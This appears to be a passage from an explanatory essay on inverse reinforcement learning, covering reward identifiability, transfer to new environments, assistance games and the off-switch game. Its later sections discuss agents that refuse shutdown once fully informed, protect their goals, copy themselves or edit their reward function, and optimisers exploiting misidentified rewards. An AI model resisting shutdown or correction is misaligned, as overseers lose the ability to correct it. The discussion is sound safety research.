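Russell argues that a reward carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. The economist Robert Lucas made a parallel argument in 1976. People change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old decisions forecasts badly under a new policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) applies Lucas's point to IRL. To predict what someone will do in a changed environment, a researcher may need the specific reward she acts on, not just any reward that fits her past behaviour.

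Engineers face the same problem when they collect demonstrations in a simulator and then run a robot in the real world, where its actions have different effects. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that simply transferring the demonstrated policy can fail there.

The argument for IRL depends on the person wanting the same things in the new environment, and on the inferred reward favouring the same actions there as her real reward does. Demonstrations don't guarantee the second condition. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. If a third place, C, becomes available, an agent that only dislikes A might be just as willing to go there.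 *Reward misidentification* occurs when an inferred reward fits the demonstrations but gives wrong values in new situations.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between reward functions behaviour can reveal, and which of the hidden differences matter. They allow the reward to depend on the next state, s′, as well as on the current state and action. One harmless difference is *potential shaping*:

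R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, can be any number for each state, except that it must be 0 in states where the process ends.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 when the commuter is on a certain bridge and 0 everywhere else. Driving onto the bridge then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to her reward. Driving off it one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 at the moment she drives on. Under R′ she appears to love reaching the bridge and hate leaving it, but the two changes cancel, so every route over the bridge has the same value as before. Over a whole journey, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where she starts.

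The cancellation does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the same behaviour is optimal under R and R′ in any environment with these states and actions. It does depend on the discount factor. If an agent used R′ with a γ of 0.5, the 10 it lost by leaving the bridge would be discounted to 5 when it drove onto the bridge. Each crossing would bring a net gain of 4, so the agent might make detours to cross the bridge.

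### Ambiguity that a new environment exposes

Another change to the reward, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each action constant. It is harmless only while the transitions stay the same.

The commuter meets a jam on the ring road three times in ten. Suppose a trip on the ring road is worth −20 to her with a jam and −10 without one, and a trip on a back road is always worth −15. The ring road's expected reward is 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × (−10) = −13, so she should take it. But a reward of +1 with a jam and −19 without one also averages −13, so it would lead to the same choice. We therefore can't tell whether she hates jams or enjoys them from her choices between the two roads, however many we observe.

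Now suppose that she moves to a city where jams occur eight times in ten.

| Reward function | Jam | Clear road | Ring road, 30% jams | Ring road, 80% jams | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | −20 | −10 | −13 | −18 | −15 |
| Redistributed | +1 | −19 | −13 | −3 | −15 |

She should now take the back road, but an agent that maximises the redistributed reward would still choose the ring road.

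The error can be arbitrarily large. We can give the ring road any average reward in the new city by solving two equations for two unknowns, the rewards for a jam and for a clear road. One equation sets the average to −13 in the old city, and the other sets it to the number we chose for the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, the reward can be redistributed so that it fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action any expected reward in the new environment. They conclude that demonstrations from one environment are too ambiguous to guarantee that the inferred reward will transfer to another.

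This result concerns what the data can rule out. An IRL algorithm with a sensible prior would probably not infer that the commuter enjoys jams, but that would be because of the prior, not her driving.

### Which uses can tolerate which ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues consider the data sufficient for a particular use if all rewards that would produce them also give the same answer for that use. Any remaining ambiguity about the reward then doesn't matter for that use.

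A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals only which actions are best in each state. Many changes to the reward leave the best actions the same, including potential shaping, redistribution and making a bad action even worse. Boltzmann choice reveals more, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. If the researcher knows β, only potential shaping and redistribution remain undetermined. The same is true if the demonstrator maximises causal entropy. In practice the researcher observes journeys rather than the whole policy, so the reward in states the demonstrator never reaches is also undetermined.

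None of this matters for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, since all the remaining rewards agree about what is optimal there. Most other kinds of data are also good enough for this purpose, but comparisons from a rater who never makes a mistake are not. Such a rater always ranks a clear ring road above the back road and the back road above a jam. The ranking would be the same if a jam were worth −40 instead of −20, but the ring road would then average −19 and the back road would be the better choice. A rater whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula is more informative, because the error rate shows how far apart two options are in value.

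These results assume unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. Even so, they explain how IRL can imitate well but fail at transfer, because the ambiguity in the inferred reward is present from the start but has no effect until the transitions change.

Ruling out rewards that depend on the next state would eliminate redistribution, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest transfer result relies on that dependence. But if the commuter's concern is the jam, a fixed reward of −13 for joining the ring road carries the old city's traffic into the new one, where the correct value is −18. Attaching the penalty to a later state, "stuck in a jam", would be better, but the algorithm would then have to work out how much of the ring road's appeal comes from joining it and how much from the states that follow.

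### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues studied this problem for rewards that depend only on the state and action, with a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. They proved that the following reward explains a given policy π for any choice of the function v:

R(s, a) = α · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Here α is the weight of the bonus, T gives the transition probabilities, and the sum runs over next states. The function v is the demonstrator's value for each state, so her behaviour in one environment gives no information about how much better she thinks one state is than another. For example, with 100 states and four actions there are 400 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 unknowns free, one for each state.

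The transition probabilities appear in the last term of the formula, so two rewards that explain the same behaviour in one environment usually predict different behaviour in another. Cao and colleagues proved that demonstrations in a second environment, or with a different discount factor, can determine the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect behaviour.

The ring road shows how this works. Assume Boltzmann choice with β = 1. In the old city the commuter takes the ring road on 88 per cent of mornings, so it must be worth 2 more than the back road. In the new city she takes it on 5 per cent, so it must be worth 3 less. Let J, C and B stand for the rewards of a jam, a clear road and the back road:

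0.3J + 0.7C − B = 2

0.8J + 0.2C − B = −3

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.5(J − C) = −5, so a jam is 10 worse than a clear road. Substituting this back shows that a clear road is 5 better than the back road. We no longer need a prior to rule out the commuter who enjoys jams.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The person must have the same reward in both environments, and the researcher must know the transitions, the discount factors and α. The environments must also differ enough. If jams occurred 31 per cent of the time in the second city instead of 80 per cent, we would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.5, and an error of 0.1 in the measured preference would become an error of 10 in the inferred dislike of jams. The theorem also allows that no single reward may explain both sets of behaviour. Finding this would be useful, because it would mean that the reward had changed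 or that one of the other assumptions was wrong.

Researchers can sometimes use a known deadline instead of the second environment. Near the deadline, a person's choices mainly reflect immediate rewards, while earlier choices also reflect what comes later, so comparing them can separate immediate rewards from later consequences. Cao and colleagues showed that this comparison identifies an unchanging reward up to a constant if the person can reach every state, their actions have sufficiently varied effects, and the researcher knows the reward at the end.

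### One informative choice

A second environment helps only if the remaining candidate rewards imply different behaviour in it. Suppose a person demonstrates the coin game from the previous section, and the coin is always at the end of the level. One candidate reward gives 1 for getting the coin, and the other gives 1 for reaching the end. Both assign the same probability to every recorded action, so in Bayesian IRL the posterior odds between them still equal the prior odds after ten thousand demonstrations.

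Now the person plays one level where she must choose between going to the coin and going to the end. Under the coin reward, going to the coin is worth 1 more than going to the end. Under the other reward, it is worth 1 less. Let the rationality parameter β be 2. If she wants the coin, she goes to it with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. If she wants to reach the end, the probability is about 0.12. She goes to the coin, which multiplies the odds by

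0.88 / 0.12 = e² ≈ 7.4.

If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, the coin reward now has a probability of 88 per cent. A second such choice raises it to 98 per cent. If the end-of-level reward had been nine times as likely beforehand, the probability of the coin reward would be 45 per cent after one choice and 86 per cent after two.

Ambiguity is much easier to resolve here than when training an agent. Ordinary demonstrations don't dilute the informative one, because each contributes a factor of 1, whereas training can stop before a rare level has changed the agent. However, the factor of 7.4 depends on β and the rest of the behavioural model, and the calculation can only compare rewards that the researcher included. If the person wants to finish quickly and picked up the coin because it was closer, neither candidate reward is right.

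### Learned rewards that rely on the wrong feature

A neural network that learns a reward from raw inputs could learn any of a vast number of functions, many of which rely on features that merely accompany what the person cares about. Researchers call this reliance *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of the problem in rewards learned from people's preferences between behaviours. Tien, He and colleagues found that irrelevant features in the input, errors in the stated preferences, and missing information about the state can make reward misidentification worse.

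They also found that optimising a misidentified reward generally makes the problem worse. The policy moves away from the behaviour the reward model was trained on and towards situations that score highly on the learned reward but poorly on the true one. A reward model can therefore fit all its data and still be badly wrong in the situations the optimised policy reaches. The study looked at rewards learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations, but an optimiser can exploit errors in either kind.

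### Averaging over the rewards that fit

Sometimes the researcher cannot use a second environment or ask for another demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli set out three ways of choosing a policy in that case. A "best-case" method picks any reward that fits, in the hope that it is the right one. Several popular IRL algorithms do this, and studies have found that they often fail in new environments. A "worst-case" method chooses the policy with the smallest regret under the least favourable reward that fits, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one available. An "average-case" method gives each reward a weight and minimises average regret. Since a policy's value is a sum of rewards, this is the same as planning with the weighted average of the reward functions.

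The result depends heavily on which rewards are in the set and how much weight each has. With the two reward functions from the table, in the city with many jams, the ring road has a regret of 3 under the commuter's real reward and none under the redistributed one. The back road has a regret of 12 under the redistributed reward and none under the real one. The worst-case method therefore wrongly chooses the ring road. The average-case method does too, unless it gives the real reward a weight of more than 80 per cent.

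In a preprint published in September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli propose a way of setting the weights without any knowledge of the domain. They show that the obvious choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, is biased because in some environments it makes one policy more likely than another before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit the values and differences in value that a reward produces, and prove that every policy of the relevant kind then starts with equal weight.

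The average of the remaining rewards is called the *reward centroid*. For a strictly optimal demonstrator, it is 1 for the action she took in each state she visited and 0 for every other action there. In a state she never visited, the algorithm gives every action the same reward. For a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy, the centroid is ln π(a | s). For the commuter who takes route A on 80 per cent of mornings, this is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B, a difference of ln 4, as before. The formulas for causal entropy and Boltzmann choice assume that the demonstrator visits every state.

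The test of the method used a grid of ten by ten cells, where the demonstrator could move in four directions or stay still. In the new environment the direction controls were reversed, so "left" moved the agent right. Planning with the centroid produced behaviour close to that of a policy designed to match the demonstrator's states and actions as closely as possible, so the agent in effect tried to replay her actions.

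This result shows how little the centroid adds to what the demonstrator did. If she pressed "right" in one cell because she wanted to reach the next, the centroid still rewards pressing "right" there, even though the button now moves the agent the other way. Transferring a reward was supposed to avoid this mistake. The simulations illustrate how the method behaves but don't measure how often it does what a demonstrator would want. The weights may also no longer be even-handed in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli mention that earlier researchers had considered the same logarithmic reward, found that it could cause errors in new environments, and so added assumptions about the reward. Lazzati and Metelli themselves claim that the centroid minimises average error when no such assumptions are available. That claim seems fair, and the centroid seems a reasonable guess, but averaging cannot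 supply information missing from the demonstrations.

### Using a language model to guess the intention

In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) look for the missing information in a language model's general knowledge. They distinguish two faults in a learned reward. It may express the wrong rule, such as "avoid laptops" when the person meant "keep liquids away from things that water would damage". Or it may be right about the training objects but give arbitrary values to new ones. For example, a reward trained on packing a paintbrush might give any value to packing modelling clay. They call the second fault misgeneralisation, but it is a fault in the reward and can occur before anyone trains an agent.

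Their method, published in March 2026, works in three steps:

1. A robot learns a reward from demonstrations, using maximum-entropy IRL in the experiments. This is one of the methods that Lazzati and Metelli class as best-case.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scenes, such as the path of a planner that just takes the shortest route. It describes the difference as an intention, for example "pack art supplies".
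3. When the robot meets a new object, the language model decides whether the object matters to that intention. If it does, the robot treats it as the corresponding training object, so that clay counts as a paintbrush. Otherwise the robot treats it as irrelevant. The original reward then scores the translated scene without any retraining.

The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with a robot arm: carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. They used over 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. For each scene, they measured how often the reward picked the movement that the person would prefer, averaged over 250 pairs of movements. The methods they compared with GIFT matched new objects to old ones by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without telling it the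 intention. GIFT did best on all four tasks, beating the next best method by 20 per cent for the backpack and the drawer and by 7 per cent for the mug and the spill. The other methods made predictable mistakes based on appearance and wording, such as matching a toothbrush to a paintbrush. In a smaller test with a physical robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone as a valuable.

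In terms of the coin example, GIFT mostly supplies better prior odds. Demonstrations with a paintbrush may fit "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies" equally well, and only the second excludes clay. The language model chooses the description that most people would probably mean. This should work well for ordinary intentions and less well for unusual ones. The experiments provide little evidence about unusual intentions because the researchers chose the intentions and generated the simulated preferences from them. Amin and colleagues also assumed that the robot had accurate labels for the objects. They note that the language model may describe an intention too broadly or too narrowly, and that the method cannot yet measure its confidence or decline to answer.

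### Distinguishing a wrong reward from a wrong goal

Reward misidentification and goal misgeneralisation can produce the same behaviour. For example, a person may want an agent to collect a coin, but the agent runs past it to the end of the level. IRL may have inferred a reward for reaching the end, and the agent correctly learned to pursue it, or IRL may have inferred the right reward and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats both as forms of causal confusion, since in each case a model relies on a feature that was only correlated with the right one in training.

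An observer can distinguish a misidentified reward from a misgeneralised agent with two tests in a level where the coin is not at the end. To test the reward, the observer shows the person two recorded runs, one that collects the coin and one that reaches the end. If the inferred reward does not give a higher score to the run she prefers, it is misidentified. This is essentially how Amin and colleagues evaluated success, so their figures measure the quality of the reward, not whether an agent trained on it would pursue it. To test the agent, the observer checks, as Langosco and colleagues do, whether its behaviour scores well on the reward it was trained on, whatever the person prefers. If the agent scores badly despite having the skill to do better, it has misgeneralised.

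Both tests are necessary because the agent's behaviour alone can mislead. If IRL wrongly infers a reward for reaching the end, and the agent trained on it happens to learn to seek the coin, the two errors cancel and the person gets what she wanted. An observer who saw only the result would think the method had worked. The errors can also combine. If IRL infers a reward for reaching the end and the agent learns only to move right, then in a level that runs from right to left the agent would reach neither the coin nor the end. Correcting the reward would not help unless someone also retrained the agent.

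The two failures are likely to occur together, because levels that always have the coin at the end leave both the demonstrations and the training ambiguous. Changing the levels helps with both problems. Two informative choices by the person may be enough to settle the reward, while the agent may need many changed levels to learn the right goal. Once the reward is right, though, a program can generate and score those levels without further demonstrations.

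## Ways to keep the agent pursuing the inferred reward

Even if IRL has returned the right reward, an agent trained on it may pursue something else. The developer could skip the training and have the agent plan with the reward directly, or train the agent on the levels where it does worst. The developer could also have the agent keep several candidate rewards and ask which is right, or keep correcting the agent after deployment.

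### Planning with the reward

A planner needs the inferred reward and a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Before each action, it simulates many sequences of actions, adds up the rewards each would collect, and takes the first step of the sequence with the highest total. For example, when roadworks close a ring road, someone marks the closure on the map and the planner finds another route without retraining.

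Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on AI systems that combine neural networks with explicit models, worries less than most alignment researchers about agents that learn the wrong goal. One reason Zhi-Xuan gives is that planners like DeepMind's AlphaGo, which uses neural networks to guide a search through possible Go moves, optimise the desired objective if they have enough computing power. Zhi-Xuan also hopes to build models of the world out of separate parts that people can read, check and edit, and acknowledges that these are minority views in the field.

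The condition about computing power matters. A planner with four possible actions has 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences to compare if it looks five steps ahead, and about 17 million if it looks twelve steps ahead. Practical planners therefore stop early and use a learned estimate, V, for everything that comes later:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Suppose the coin is twelve steps to the left, the end of the level is twelve steps to the right, and the planner searches five steps ahead. No five-step plan reaches either place, so every r is 0 and the plans' scores differ only in V. If V was learned on levels where the coin was always at the end, it might be 0.9 for a position five steps nearer the end and 0.1 for one five steps nearer the coin. The planner then goes right, even though it has the correct reward function built in. A search deep enough to reach the coin would count its actual reward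 of 1, which exceeds any estimate below 1. Deeper search therefore helps, and the remaining danger depends on how much of each score comes from V.

A planner also has to recognise the things its reward refers to. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Russell objected to the claim that nobody knows how to make modern AI systems play assistance games, noting that AlphaZero and its relatives are old-fashioned search programs. Yudkowsky agreed that such systems appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, provided the test is no more varied than the training. But he said this works only for goals that programmers can define in terms of sensor readings or an environment they know completely. They can reward a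 certain webcam image of paperclips, but they don't know how to direct such a system at the actual paperclips beyond the camera. The commuter's dislike of traffic jams raises the same difficulty, because a network has to identify the jams and may have learned to identify something else.

Rohin Shah thinks assistance games are a great framework, and he would be excited about them if artificial general intelligence looked likely to come from explicit planning or search. He doesn't expect them to work for scaled-up deep learning. In deep learning, training searches for a program that scores well, and that program makes the agent's decisions. The program itself would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them, but many programs behave identically on the training inputs, and only some of them reason this way.

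### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether assistance games can work beyond toy problems. Their experiment had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. Each goal was a structure in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A player sees the blueprint of a house, but an assistant does not. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each correct action by either adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect action subtracts 1.

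A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Its assistant had to learn to guess the goal and act on the guess at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing.

AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A network takes the history of the game and outputs four things: what to do next, how much reward to expect, which type of block belongs in each place, and what the player will do next. A search uses these outputs to compare sequences of actions. For example, if the network gives an 80 per cent probability that brick belongs in an empty space, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. At 50 per cent the expected reward is zero, and the assistant may do better to watch the player for longer.

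A simulated player completed 71 per cent of a house alone and 80 per cent with the assistant, while the player's actions fell from 200 to 158. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house. In a study with real people, participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. It also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

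This is good evidence that assistance games can scale, but much weaker evidence that planning protects against wrong goals. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the policy act alone, the assistant did just as well. Without the search, the assistant is the kind of trained policy that planning was supposed to replace. The test houses were new but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiment did not vary a feature that had stayed constant in training. The network learned to predict goals because the simulation supplied the correct blueprint for every training house, and nobody has a comparable blueprint of what a person wants in general.

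The results also depended on the simulated player. Models that chose near-optimal actions predicted real players' moves far worse than models that imitated recorded games. An imitation model with a memory did better than one that used only the current state, which slightly supports the objection that behaviour depends on history.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This could encourage the assistant to ask clarifying questions. But the assistant would be a network trained on a limited set of conversations, so Shah's doubt would still apply.

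### Training where regret is highest

In the earlier coin example, an agent that always goes to the end of the level has an average regret of only 0.02, but its regret is 1, the largest possible, in the 2 per cent of levels where the coin is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training that minimises the largest regret instead of the average. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

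Their theorem guarantees that this works under ideal conditions. The agent can observe which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a maximum regret of zero. If training finds a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero, its regret is at most ε in every level, and its average loss is at most ε for any mixture of levels after deployment. With ε = 0.05, training could not stop with the agent that ignores the coin, even if the coin had moved in only one level in a million. If the adversary finds levels that are slightly less bad than the worst ones, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

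The adversary maximises regret rather than minimising the agent's score, because a level with the lowest possible score may be impossible to solve. If walls block every path to the coin, for example, every agent scores 0. An adversary that minimised the score could keep choosing this level, and the agent would learn nothing from it. Regret on this level is also 0, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that maximises regret would choose other levels.

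Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one set, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless it was elsewhere in at least about 10 per cent of the training levels. All the regret-based methods worked at 1 per cent, and some worked at lower percentages. The best method created new levels by editing stored ones and used the exact regret, which a graph algorithm calculated for each maze. With this method, the mouse learned the right goal in all three kinds of maze at every positive percentage tested, down to one level in 100,000.

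The methods failed when informative levels were extremely rare, because an adversary that can only replay levels it has already encountered cannot use a kind that never turns up. The edits in the main experiments also could not turn an uninformative level into an informative one. With edits that could, the method worked even if all the original training levels were uninformative.

The other cause of failure was poor estimates of regret. Outside simple mazes, nobody can calculate the best possible score, so the researchers also tried using the agent's own best score in each level. In their third game, a version of the one with keys and chests, the level-editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Suppose the best possible score in a level with few chests is 1, but an agent that wastes time on spare keys has never scored above 0.4. Its estimated regret is then close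 to 0, so the adversary does not choose the level, although the true regret is at least 0.6.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that the method will improve as AI systems do, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing situations that expose a misgeneralised goal. That seems plausible, but the guarantee covers only levels the developer's simulator can produce.

The method also needs the inferred reward to be correct in those revealing situations. If IRL wrongly infers that the goal is to reach the end of the level, the adversary will find the levels where the agent still goes for the coin, and training will remove that habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the goal in unusual levels as uncertain.

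### Treating a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had already proposed a way of deciding how uncertain to be. Their method starts with a reward that a designer wrote by hand, and treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose it with a particular training environment in mind, so it is good evidence about behaviour there and poor evidence about anything that environment lacked. They express this as a variant of Boltzmann choice:

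P(written reward | true reward R) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the value under R of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible R.

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target, preferably along dirt paths and not over grass. The designer forgot about lava, and the training map has none. The robot's behaviour in training therefore earns the same true reward whether lava is worth −10 or +10, so the written reward gives no evidence about which value is right. The robot should remain as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. The same reasoning applies to a reward inferred by IRL, since demonstrations also reveal little about places the demonstrator never visited.

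Uncertainty about the reward does not protect the robot if it only maximises expected reward. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and driving through it saves 2 compared with going round. The lava's average value is 0, so the robot expects to gain 2 and drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample possible rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The worst case for driving through the lava is −10 + 2 = −8, so this robot goes round.

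In tests on maps with 5 per cent lava, robots that took the written reward literally often drove into it, while the cautious robots mostly avoided it. Caution also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

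Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because only differences between rewards affect behaviour and each candidate reward therefore has an arbitrary zero point. Suppose A is 2 better than B under one candidate and 1 worse under the other. If B counts as 0 under both, A's worst score is −1 and the robot chooses B. If A counts as 0, B's worst score is −2 and the robot chooses A. Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely because of these arbitrary zero points. The designer's choice of reference point determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. If the reference is the robot's starting position, it tends to stay there. In these experiments, the best reference was the average behaviour from training, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary.

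A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the key next step was to use the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their inference method.

### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an agent considers two goals equally likely. Pursuing the right one is worth 1, pursuing the wrong one is worth 0, and asking the person first subtracts 0.1. If the agent guesses, its expected value is 0.5. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking remains worthwhile until the agent is more than 90 per cent sure which goal is right.

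Two informative choices by the person can be enough for the agent to stop asking. In the previous section, the first choice raised the probability of the coin reward to 88 per cent and the second raised it to 98 per cent, so the agent would still ask after the first but not after the second. The last column of the table shows how the decision changes if the penalty for pursuing the wrong goal is 10.

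| Confidence in the likelier goal | Ask first | Act now, mistakes cost nothing | Act now, mistakes cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | −4.50 |
| 88% | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.32 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

When mistakes are serious, the agent keeps asking until it is about 99.1 per cent sure. When the person is unreliable, it has less reason to ask. If her answers are right only 80 per cent of the time, following them is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so an agent that is 75 per cent sure would do better to act alone.

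Questions can also settle things that demonstrations leave open, such as whether the commuter hates jams.

The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to let people switch it off. In the off-switch game, devised by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, an agent can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. In Russell's example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel. The benefit to its owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant proposes the booking first, the owner accepts only when the benefit is positive, which happens 60 per cent of the time. The average benefit in those cases is 30, so proposing is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* stresses that the incentive depends on uncertainty. If the assistant knows the benefit, it gains nothing by letting the owner decide.

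### Fully updated deference

This is the basis of an objection from MIRI known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers to people only because it has something to learn from them will stop once it has nothing left to learn. It might stop even sooner, because by its own calculations it can do better by refusing to be switched off, continuing to gather information about what people want, and then acting on its conclusions.

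Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The system can ask people what the colour is and then make the paperclips, so it doesn't need to let them take over just because they know the colour and it does not.

Shah does not think that a fully informed agent's refusal to be switched off is necessarily a fault. In his comparison, a toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, but parents who cared about the toddler would not act on that wish. He also expects a well-designed agent to learn for a long time before it commits to a reward. With billions of years ahead of it, the agent could reasonably take a thousand years to learn a single bit about the reward if doing so had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. He concedes that if the agent misinterprets human behaviour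 slightly, it may settle on a slightly wrong reward, and that even this might be catastrophic.

Russell answered that the paperclip example assumes a badly chosen prior. A reward that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever people say or do. If the agent gives some probability to every reward that people might have, it should not become certain of a terrible one. Even if the prior excludes the true reward but includes one that delivers 99.9 per cent of its value, Russell thinks people would probably still do far better than they would by their own efforts.

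Yudkowsky replied that the agent doesn't need to be certain of the reward to stop learning. It stops when it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering, and then maximises the average of the rewards it still considers possible. He thinks that for any learning rule people know how to write down, this average would be far from what they want. Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side, but describes the central disagreement as whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

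Hadfield-Menell told Filan about experiments with a version of the off-switch game with many rounds, in which a person gives orders and the agent decides whether to obey. Extra features that had nothing to do with the person's wishes did little harm, because the agent eventually ruled them out. But when the agent lacked features that mattered to the person, it could become confidently wrong, and sometimes it disobeyed in the first round. This suggests that developers should include too many candidate rewards rather than too few, although the agent will then need more information before it is useful.

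Hadfield-Menell also pointed out that an agent never finishes learning if people's preferences can drift. Suppose the agent in the table is 98 per cent sure of the person's goal, and each month she has a 5 per cent chance of switching to the other goal. Without new evidence, the agent is 93 per cent sure after one month and 89 per cent sure after two, when asking becomes worthwhile again. The second objection to IRL was that intentions change, but such changes would help with the first objection if the developer includes them in the model.

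All of this assumes an agent that calculates with probabilities over rewards, so Shah's doubt about deep learning applies here too. Hadfield-Menell himself said that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. He did not think current methods could track uncertainty about goals well enough in systems capable of causing one.

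### Correction after deployment

Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation train an agent, stop, and then test it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the problem is different for an agent that never stops learning. If such an agent misgeneralises and overrates a new plan, it will try the plan, receive little reward, and revise its estimate. He compares this to a chess program that learns early on that losing its queen is bad, but later learns that sacrificing it is sometimes brilliant.

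He makes two exceptions. Learning can't repair an irreversible action, such as the agent editing the reward function or copying itself, and it can't correct an agent that deliberately avoids situations where it would discover its mistake.

The tree-chopping agent from Shah and colleagues' experiments fits both the argument and the first exception. It eventually learned to limit its chopping, but in the version where the trees could die out, it learned this too late.

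A commenter who debated this with Byrnes thought Byrnes was considering only cases that were slightly unfamiliar. Some differences between goals may never affect the reward, such as whether an agent values all sentient minds or only happy humans made of flesh and bone. The commenter also expected that a sufficiently coherent AI system would protect its existing goals from further change, and would eventually work on problems where people could no longer judge the results. Byrnes agreed that self-modification was an important example of an irreversible action, and that nobody could write a reward function reliable enough to judge AI behaviour all the way to superintelligence.

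In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied the concern that agents will protect their goals. The values an agent already has can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong found that the manipulation problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warned that this design may be too restrictive. His result supports keeping several candidate rewards over training an agent on one and hoping to correct it later.

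IRL makes continued learning after deployment more practical because a computer can use the inferred reward to score the agent's behaviour at any time, even when no person is watching. But if the reward is wrong in a new situation, continued learning will train the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

Asking before irreversible actions would cover Byrnes's first exception, and the table shows why an agent that could still make serious mistakes should be slow to stop asking. But this works only if the agent recognises that an action is irreversible and is still unsure of its goal. A policy that learned to run to the end of the level has no other candidate goal, so it has nothing to ask about.

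## Why some intentions cannot be written as values of states

Part of Flint's objection is that what a person wants now can depend on how the present situation came about. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can reflect the past only if the state includes information about it. This objection is about the reward itself, unlike goal misgeneralisation, which concerns what an agent does with a reward.

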